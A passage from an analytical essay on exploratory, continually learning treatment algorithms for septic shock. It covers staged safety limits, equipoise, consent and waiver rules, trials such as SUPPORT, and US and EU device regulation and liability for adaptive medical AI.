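Investigators could combine these limits and relax them one stage at a time. For example, they could do this for the decision of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, which CASPER is studying with fixed thresholds.

A panel of intensive-care doctors would first list the options they considered reasonable for each kind of patient. The software would block everything else, including vasopressin for anyone already showing signs of lost blood supply to the gut or fingers. A frozen policy would then treat a few patients at a time, starting with choices close to usual practice. If no early harm appeared, investigators would randomise several hundred patients between the permitted options with fixed probabilities.

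The algorithm would start to learn only after that, by changing the odds at scheduled analyses. In the final stage, it would learn about several linked decisions in the same patient, with an exploration budget for each patient.

| Part of the scheme | Clinical precedent |
|---|---|
| Only options that doctors consider reasonable | Yes, in REMAP-CAP |
| A few patients at first, with no skipped doses | Yes, in dose-finding trials |
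| Preset stopping rules | Yes, in many trials |
| Odds that change at scheduled analyses | Yes, for one choice per treatment domain |
| Early signs of harm that pause the algorithm | Partly: dose-finding trials use side effects this way |
| Automatic return to standard care | Partly: the iNCDSS protocol had a glucose trigger, followed by doctors' review |
| An exploration budget for each patient | No, only in simulation |
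| Learning a sequence of intensive-care doses | No, this is a proposal |

The early signs would have to appear within hours, and could include a sustained fall in blood pressure, a new abnormal heart rhythm, or cold and discolored fingers. If investigators used the prostate cancer trial's rule and began by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely, two events among the first three or first six patients would stop the study. But many patients with septic shock have such events under ordinary care, so a fixed threshold of 20% could stop a harmless policy. The investigators would need to compare the rate with that of similar patients treated at the same time.

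Some harms might give no early sign, so deaths and amputations would still need their own stopping rules, even though those rules would take longer to trigger.

The software could return a patient to standard care when that patient used up the budget, a measurement went missing or an early sign of harm appeared. It could also stop exploring in every patient when the study as a whole crossed a boundary. Staff would need to be ready to take over immediately. Even then, a patient who had spent eight hours on an unusual combination of doses might not regain the chance of survival they had on arrival.

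### Who sets the numbers

A halfway check reduces the expected loss from 160 lives to 94. Whether 94 is acceptable can't be calculated, because it depends on how much risk today's patients should bear for the benefit of later ones. A policy that raised survival by two percentage points would save 2,000 of 100,000 later patients, but none of those 2,000 would have taken the risk of testing it.

Every symbol in the formulas involves a similar judgment. Choosing $\alpha = 0.25$ means deciding that an overdose is three times as bad as an underdose. Choosing $\delta = 0.05$ means accepting a one in 20 chance that the guarantee fails. Putting death and the loss of a hand on one scale means deciding how many lost hands are as bad as one death.

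Dose-finding trials already set risk limits. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues explain that clinicians choose a target rate of side effects before the trial, with help from a statistician, based on how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. Some trials have accepted a rate as high as 40%. That may be reasonable for someone with advanced cancer and few other options, but many patients with septic shock survive with ordinary care, so they have more to lose from an experiment.

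For a sepsis policy that learns on patients, intensive-care doctors and nurses could define the forbidden treatments and the early signs of harm. Statisticians could calculate how many patients each proposed limit would require and how many deaths it might allow. Survivors of sepsis and bereaved families should help choose among those limits, particularly when choosing between a risk of death and a risk of severe disability. The developers could explain what their algorithm needs in order to learn, but they shouldn't have the final say, because a looser limit would make their system more likely to show a result.

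## What must patients agree to, and who must approve a system that keeps learning?

Even after settling the risk limits, a hospital would need consent from patients or their families, or a legal basis for going without it, before switching the algorithm on. It would also need approval from an ethics board and probably from a device regulator. These requirements depend largely on whether the algorithm is treating patients or experimenting on them.

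### Research, treatment or both?

Suppose a doctor gives our patient with septic shock a quick half litre of fluid to see whether the heart responds. This small experiment, called a fluid challenge, counts as treatment because the doctor uses the result to treat the same patient an hour later. An algorithm might give the same half litre for a different purpose, to learn how to treat next month's patients.

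Practice and research are traditionally distinguished by purpose. The Belmont Report, which has guided American research ethics since the late 1970s, defines practice as care designed solely to benefit an individual patient, and research as activity designed to produce generalizable knowledge. *Blurred Lines* (2019) traces the Common Rule, the main US rules on research, to scandals in which researchers harmed the people they studied. The rules protect participants from investigators who may take unjustified risks with them in pursuit of knowledge. *Blurred Lines* also warns that separating research from practice too strictly could stifle innovation and impair care.

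Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified*, as Research?, argue that medical software which keeps learning from its patients is on the research side. They give several reasons:

- Training the software in the first place is research, and learning after release is the same process.
- The patient would usually get the same benefit from a version that didn't learn from their data, so the learning is for other people.
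- The manufacturer gains from every extra user, and may want to recruit patients with rare conditions even when the system isn't the best choice for them.
- The software may learn something false, and doctors' understanding of it may go out of date even if it only improves.

They make an exception for a device that learns about one patient solely to treat that patient, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's seizures. The exception does not apply if the manufacturer also uses the results to improve other people's devices.

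The first reason is weaker than it seems, because researchers can often train a model on anonymous records without consent. Calling later learning "research" therefore doesn't settle how much protection patients need. The second reason is stronger, especially for exploration. Sparrow and colleagues mostly discuss systems that update themselves based on patients' outcomes. An exploring algorithm also changes the treatment, so the patient may do worse than with a frozen version of the same policy.

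In a *learning health system*, hospitals continually study their own care and use the results to improve it. *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* (Califf, Faden and colleagues, 2023) describes trials within ordinary care as an important part of this cycle. Supporters of such systems would rather not base oversight on whether an activity is called research, and Faden and others had earlier argued that it should depend on the activity's risks and benefits. Sparrow and colleagues reply that the relationship with the patient also matters, because a doctor should put the patient first while a developer aims to improve the model.

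In *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, Mitchell (2024) reports that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, proposes treating adaptive software as a trainee under a senior doctor's supervision, since both make mistakes and keep changing. This is a good model for giving a system more authority in stages. But a learning system might pick the treatment that looks worse to find out what happens, which a trainee isn't supposed to do. Its errors can also spread much faster than one trainee's, reaching every bed in 50 hospitals overnight.

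Binkley, Meda and de Lara ask in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS* (2024) whether systems that keep learning are research, quality improvement or both. An algorithm that explores seems to be both. Most of its choices are attempts to give the patient the best treatment and a few are partly experiments, but the patient can't accept only the first kind if one program makes them all. Under the Belmont Report's general rule, any element of research calls for ethics review, so classifying the algorithm as both has the same practical result as calling it research.

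### Can equipoise justify one exploratory dose?

Doctors who randomise patients usually justify this by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman gave the idea its standard form in 1987. He argued that a doctor with a hunch can still enrol patients in good conscience if informed colleagues disagree.

The algorithm's estimate is also something like a hunch, with a probability attached. In the invented example from the start, estimated survival was 70% with a higher vasopressor dose and 66% with fluid, with about a 32% chance that fluid was really better. Experts who saw those figures might well remain divided, since only 30 patients had received fluid. Giving the next patient fluid could then be acceptable by Freedman's standard, even though the algorithm estimates lower survival with fluid.

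Evidence can be strong enough to change the odds of assigning each treatment without being strong enough to establish which is better. This answers the objection that if the algorithm's estimates are good enough to choose treatments, they should also count as evidence that fluid is worse, and if they aren't, the algorithm shouldn't be choosing. Ordinary trials also assign treatments before the evidence is conclusive. A trial that split patients equally would give half of them fluid, for an average expected loss of two percentage points in survival. Thompson sampling would give it to 32% of patients, for an average expected loss of about 1.3 points. The algorithm seems more callous because it calculates the loss before each choice, while investigators in an ordinary trial usually avoid seeing which group is doing better.

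That defence no longer holds once enough evidence accumulates. If the chance that fluid is better fell to 2%, Thompson sampling would still give it to about 20 of the next 1,000 patients, and few experts would defend those choices. The protocol would need to remove an option once its chance of being best dropped below a set level, even if the algorithm could still learn from it.

A harder problem is that equipoise concerns questions experts have considered, such as whether early vasopressin helps in septic shock, whereas an exploratory choice concerns one patient at hour 16, with a particular lactate level and norepinephrine dose, and two litres of fluid already given. Experts have formed no opinion on most such combinations, which is a much weaker reason to experiment than informed disagreement. They might also accept each of 20 choices separately but strongly object to the sequence.

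So equipoise can justify putting an option on the algorithm's list for a type of patient, but it can't justify every exploratory dose the algorithm then picks from it. Justifying those doses also requires that the expected loss be small and limited in advance, and that the patient agree to bear it. Sparrow and colleagues note that recent scholarship tends not to require any personal benefit from research, but the healthy volunteers who accept risks in early drug trials with no prospect of medical benefit have chosen to take part.

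### What a consent form would have to say

US rules require investigators to explain the study's purpose and procedures, the foreseeable risks, the alternatives and the right to refuse. For a study of when to start vasopressin, an honest form might read something like this:

> You have septic shock. Doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In this study, a computer program decides when to start it, from times our doctors consider reasonable. It usually picks the time that looks best so far. Sometimes it picks another, partly to help us learn how to treat future patients. We estimate that these choices could lower your chance of survival by up to one percentage point over your whole stay, but we could be wrong. The program changes as it learns, so it may treat you differently on Thursday than on Monday. Your doctor can overrule it at any time. If you refuse, or stop later,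 you will get our usual care.

If the program only advises doctors, the consent form has to say so, because a patient may accept a program that suggests a drug to a doctor but not one that starts the drug itself. The stated risk should cover the whole hospital stay, because small losses at each decision add up.

In an ordinary drug trial, the patient agrees to a treatment that investigators can describe, whereas a patient treated by a system that keeps learning agrees to a procedure for changing the treatment. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that such software can change over time and can also come to differ between hospitals that started with identical copies. Past performance figures may therefore not describe the version a patient gets. Investigators could still state what won't change,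 such as the permitted drugs, the maximum dose and the limit on risk.

US rules also say that, where appropriate, investigators should promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Every update to a learning algorithm is a new finding. Telling a very sick patient about each one would be unreasonable, but saying nothing until the study ends would defeat the purpose of the promise. The investigators would have to decide beforehand how large a change is worth reporting.

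Patients who refuse must have a real alternative. If a hospital has used the system for three years, its doctors may be out of practice at making these decisions alone, and "usual care" may no longer exist. The hospital could keep a frozen policy for patients who don't want to take part in the learning. A patient who objects to any software would still need a doctor who can make these decisions without it.

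When a patient withdraws, staff can stop the program from choosing further doses, although they may have to reduce a vasopressor gradually. They can also stop collecting data for the study. But the algorithm has already learned from the patient's earlier treatment and may have chosen different doses for other patients as a result. Under FDA policy for the trials it regulates, data collected before withdrawal stay in the study because removing them could bias the results. The consent form should state this plainly, since many people would assume that their data will be deleted if they leave.

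*Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) separates respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit patients and to treat them fairly. A signed consent form, however well written, helps with the first but doesn't make a badly designed policy safe. An ethics board shouldn't approve such a policy on the grounds that patients were warned.

### Why the first patients need more than a thank-you

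The algorithm has the least data when it starts, so its first patients face the most exploration and the most mistakes. One defence of exposing them to this is that nobody chooses when to get sepsis. Each person could be an early patient but is much more likely to be a later one, so most people would gain from a system that learns. Another defence is that current patients have benefited from the risks that participants in earlier trials took.

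This works only if the early and later patients come from the same groups. If developers first use the system in hospitals for the poor and later sell it to private hospitals, poor patients take the risk for a benefit that goes to private patients.

Data from some early patients may even make care worse for people like them. Suppose starting vasopressin earlier raises survival by two percentage points in 80% of patients and lowers it by three points in the other 20%. If the algorithm can't tell the groups apart, it will find an average gain of one point and adopt the earlier start for everyone, including the smaller group, which supplied a fifth of the data and is harmed by the change. Sparrow and colleagues think such results would be very hard to justify to research subjects, and they expect them to severely limit systems that pool data from many sites. Letting each hospital's copy learn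 separately would help some minorities, but each copy would have less data and might need to explore for longer.

Investigators could reduce the unfairness by checking results in each group before releasing an update and starting in hospitals with enough staff to catch mistakes. They could also compensate injured participants, which US rules don't require. For research with more than minimal risk, investigators only have to tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available.

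### What SUPPORT showed about comparing accepted treatments

An algorithm may add risk even if it chooses only among treatments that doctors already use. The best-known reason to think so is a trial in premature babies.

From 2005 to 2009, SUPPORT enrolled 1,316 babies born at 24 to 27 weeks. Doctors at the time kept the oxygen saturation of such babies anywhere between 85% and 95%. Too much oxygen can damage the eyes, while too little can harm the brain or kill. The investigators randomly assigned each baby to the lower or upper part of the accepted range, and altered the monitors so that staff couldn't tell which part a baby was assigned to.

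| | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe eye disease, among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |

In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, the US agency that oversees federally funded research, found that the consent forms did not properly describe the risks. Many forms described the treatments as standard care and understated any added danger. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and some ethicists agreed with the agency. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, and other ethicists defended the investigators. They argued that nobody knew beforehand that the lower range would lead to more deaths, and that babies in the trial did at least as well as similar babies outside it.

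The trial could change each baby's risks, although its defenders were right that it may not have raised the average risk. A baby whose doctor would have aimed for an oxygen saturation of 92% might get 87% instead, with a lower risk of eye damage and a higher risk of death. The parents had a reason to care about that tradeoff even if they couldn't know which way it would go. The investigators had made death part of the trial's main outcome, so they had at least considered that death rates might differ between the groups.

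The agency suspended its enforcement action later in 2013. In 2014 it proposed guidance under which risks count as research risks if a study changes which ones a patient faces. Some families sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they hadn't shown that the trial caused their children's injuries. The ruling left open whether the consent forms were good enough.

The vasopressin study would raise the same issue. Doctors start the drug at norepinephrine doses from 10 to 35 micrograms a minute, all accepted choices. An algorithm that starts it at 14 instead of 26 for our patient still changes the patient's risks, and the consent form has to describe how.

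### Patients who can't consent

Many patients in septic shock cannot consent because they are confused, sedated or on a ventilator. Researchers usually ask a relative who has legal authority to decide. But the relative may be hard to reach, and someone who has just learned that a parent may die will struggle to think about exploration. US rules provide two ways to proceed without consent.

The first is a waiver. An ethics board can grant one if all of these are true:

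- The research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
- Investigators couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable data, it couldn't practicably use anonymous data instead.
- The waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, investigators will give participants more information afterwards.

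In a rule that took effect in 2024, the FDA adopted matching criteria for the trials it regulates. A study of toothbrushing reminders might meet them, but a study that experiments with vasopressors wouldn't if "minimal risk" is taken literally.

Some boards apply the minimal-risk test to the *added* risk of being assigned one common treatment instead of another. Vanderbilt University ran a trial on this basis in 15,802 intensive-care patients, published in 2018. Each unit alternated monthly between two common types of intravenous fluid, and the ethics board waived consent. Among patients with sepsis, 25.2% of those given balanced fluid died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 29.4% of those given saline. The trial did a lot of good, and hospitals had already been giving both fluids without asking patients. But a difference of about four deaths per 100 patients is hard to reconcile with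 minimal risk, and the board could not have ruled out a difference that large in advance.

The second way is the US exception for emergency research, which dates from 1996. It allows higher risks but has stricter conditions:

- The patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study is needed to find out what works.
- The patient can't consent, treatment has to start before a representative can, and investigators couldn't have identified likely patients and asked them beforehand.
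- Taking part offers a prospect of direct benefit, and the risks are reasonable given what doctors know about the illness and its treatment.
- The study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise.
- Investigators try to reach a representative during the period when treatment can still work, and give any family member they reach the chance to object.
- They consult the community beforehand, announce the study publicly before and after, and appoint an independent monitoring committee.

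The prospect of direct benefit is hard to show for an algorithm that sometimes picks the option it rates lower. Investigators could argue that the patient benefits from the program as a whole, since the rule concerns participation in the study rather than each dose. They would need evidence that the program, including its exploration, is likely to do at least as well as ordinary care, and a favourable off-policy estimate wouldn't be enough.

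The exception is also hard to apply because a sepsis policy makes decisions for three days, while the exception suits emergencies like cardiac arrest, where doctors have minutes. It might cover the first dose or two, but if our patient's daughter arrives at hour 3, the investigators can no longer say that asking is impossible, and they need her agreement for the other 18.

Intensive-care trials in several other countries use *deferred consent*, in which investigators enrol the patient first, then ask the patient or family to agree to continue. REMAP-CAP used it where local law allowed. A trial of severely ill children with fever in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, published in 2011, also used it. Investigators asked parents for brief spoken agreement first and full consent later. Doctors around the world recommended giving such children fluid rapidly, but in the trial this raised deaths within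 48 hours from 7.3% to about 10.5%. Waiting for full consent could have prevented this finding, and doctors elsewhere would have kept giving children the fluid.

Nobody can consent to a dose that the patient has already had, so the family instead decides whether the study continues and whether investigators may use the data. Those decisions can distort what the algorithm learns. Suppose 1,000 patients get treatment A and 300 die, while 1,000 get B and 200 die. If investigators can't reach half of the bereaved families and leave those patients out, the death rates fall from 30% and 20% to 17.6% and 11.1%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5, and both treatments look much safer than they are. Some ethics boards therefore let investigators keep data on patients who died before anyone could ask for consent.

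EU law on device studies has its own emergency provision that would be hard for an exploring policy to meet. The study must be possible only in emergencies, offer a likely direct benefit, and add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. If the patient or representative later refuses consent, they can object to the use of data already collected, so an algorithm that updates every week would need a way to retrain without that patient's data.

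For a policy that learns over a whole hospital stay, the most defensible approach is probably to start everyone on ordinary care and let the algorithm explore only after someone has agreed. This would rule out exploration in the first few hours, which may be the most important. It would also leave out patients with no family nearby, so the policy would learn less about them.

### Software that changes after approval

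An ethics board decides whether a study may go ahead, and regulators decide whether a company may sell the device. Most medical AI they have authorised is *locked*, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A frozen policy is locked. A policy that learns is harder to approve because its first update makes it slightly different from the product the regulator examined.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a partial solution, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and can then make them without a new application each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has to describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, manufacturers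 should also say whether changes will happen automatically or by hand, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary by hospital or patient. The label should tell users that the device has a plan. *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, stresses that the exemption applies only to changes the plan covers.

These plans suit software that reads scans. Every month the manufacturer can retrain it, test it on images with a known diagnosis and release the new version if it does better. A sepsis policy can't be tested this way because there is no set of known correct treatments to compare it with. Showing that an update lowers mortality from 30% to 28% would take about 16,200 patients, or just over three years at 100 patients a week. Monthly updates would have to be approved using off-policy estimates or short-term measures such as blood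 pressure, and with either one, a change that increases deaths could be approved.

A change plan also doesn't make exploration ordinary use, because the plan covers how a device may change between versions, while an exploring device experiments as it treats someone. In the United States, a study of a device that could seriously harm patients needs an *investigational device exemption*, approved by both the FDA and an ethics board. A vasopressor policy that explored would almost certainly need one. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that updating an algorithm during a trial can put patients at risk before anyone has validated the new version. Investigators could partly address this risk by seeking approval for the learning rule itself, with its limits and stopping rules, as adaptive trials already do.

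No regulator appears to have authorised a treatment device that explores on patients to improve care for others. The closest example is the iLet, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in 2023. It starts with little more than the user's weight and keeps adjusting its doses based on that person's glucose response. This fits the exception that Sparrow and colleagues make for learning that serves one patient, since the pump does not give one person a dose to find out what to give the next.

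American policy is still changing. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's response, the discussion paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A sepsis policy that controls a pump would rank near the top on both. But these two measures alone don't distinguish a frozen policy from one that experiments, so regulators would also need to consider whether a policy experiments. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

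A hospital might also build a system for its own patients and never sell it. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, as RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports. He opposes both treating these systems like commercial devices and ignoring them. The lack of separate rules matters for online learning because these centres have the data, patients and researchers to try it first.

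### The European rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer of higher-risk devices needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. Software that informs treatment decisions goes in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, so a vasopressor policy belongs in that class. The notified body must also assess significant changes to a device.

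The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices of this kind. Three of them bear directly on learning:

- People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. The Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on it too much.
- If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later learning.
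- Changes that the developer specified in advance, and that the original assessment covered, don't require a new assessment. This is close to the American change plan.

The duty to control biased outputs would cover a policy that wrongly rejects a treatment and never tries it again. Some exploration would help correct that mistake, so this safety duty could be a reason to let learning systems experiment, but it doesn't override the rules on consent.

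These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and that AI in them should be regulated mainly through device law. Neither proposal would remove the need for a certificate, or for ethics approval of a trial.

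EU data protection law also gives people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them on its own. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* interprets these as rights to human oversight and a second opinion. A second opinion is useful for an eye scan, but much less useful after a pump has already changed an unconscious patient's dose.

### Who answers for a bad dose?

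Suppose the system recommends vasopressin, the doctor agrees, and the patient loses a hand. An American court would normally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and the software's recommendation is not a defence in itself. The doctor is fairly safe from liability if the dose was within ordinary practice, but would otherwise have to explain why it was reasonable to trust the software. That may be difficult if nobody can say how the software reached its answer.

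If the doctor overrides the system and the patient dies, the legal test is the same, but the family's lawyer can point to the rejected recommendation in the chart. Both risks push doctors toward accepting only advice that matches what they would have done anyway, so a policy that differs from usual practice would have little chance to help patients.

Exploration makes this worse. A doctor who sees "start vasopressin" will assume the system ranked it highest. If the system ranked waiting higher and suggested vasopressin to gather data, the doctor takes responsibility for a decision without knowing the reason for it. The screen should therefore mark exploratory choices. But doctors will probably reject many of the marked ones, and these vetoes bring back confounding. To avoid this, doctors could approve the list of acceptable options for each patient before the algorithm picks one. They would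 then have a medical reason for every option, and late vetoes should be rare.

When the pump changes the dose and no clinician sees the change, it makes little sense to blame the nurse at the bedside. Responsibility falls instead on the hospital that installed and monitored the system and on the company that made it. Patients in the United States may find it hard to sue the company, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that FDA approval by the strictest route blocks many state-law claims over a device's design. Most devices, however, reach the market by easier routes that give manufacturers less protection from these claims.

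A new, stricter European product liability law will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer that still controls updates can't avoid liability just by showing that the defect appeared later. This gives developers a reason to keep a copy of every version of a policy, since nobody could otherwise determine which version chose a patient's dose.

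Investigators could avoid much of the argument over injuries by agreeing before a trial to pay for serious ones without requiring proof of fault. Fault would be especially hard to prove in these trials. The families in SUPPORT couldn't show that one assigned oxygen range had caused a particular child's injury, and a patient given 20 successive doses would find it even harder to show what caused theirs.

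### AI that prescribes without a doctor

In 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. By July the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). In October the state also authorised a way for AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne, though WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by four companies and says two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

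These pilots give software more authority, but there is no public sign that any of the systems learns on patients, meaning that it chooses a treatment partly to discover its effect. Prescription renewal leaves little room for this because the patient already takes the drug, and the system mainly decides whether to continue it or send the patient to a doctor. An acne system could in principle try different creams and learn from the results, and the harm from a poor choice would usually be mild and reversible.

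The pilots also show that a state can let software do a doctor's job while the FDA is still deciding how to regulate it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States traditionally license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a system that acts as both could need permission from each. If one of these companies later let its system explore, the experiment would need an ethics board's approval in addition to the licence to prescribe, and patients would have to be told that some of their prescriptions were chosen partly to benefit others.
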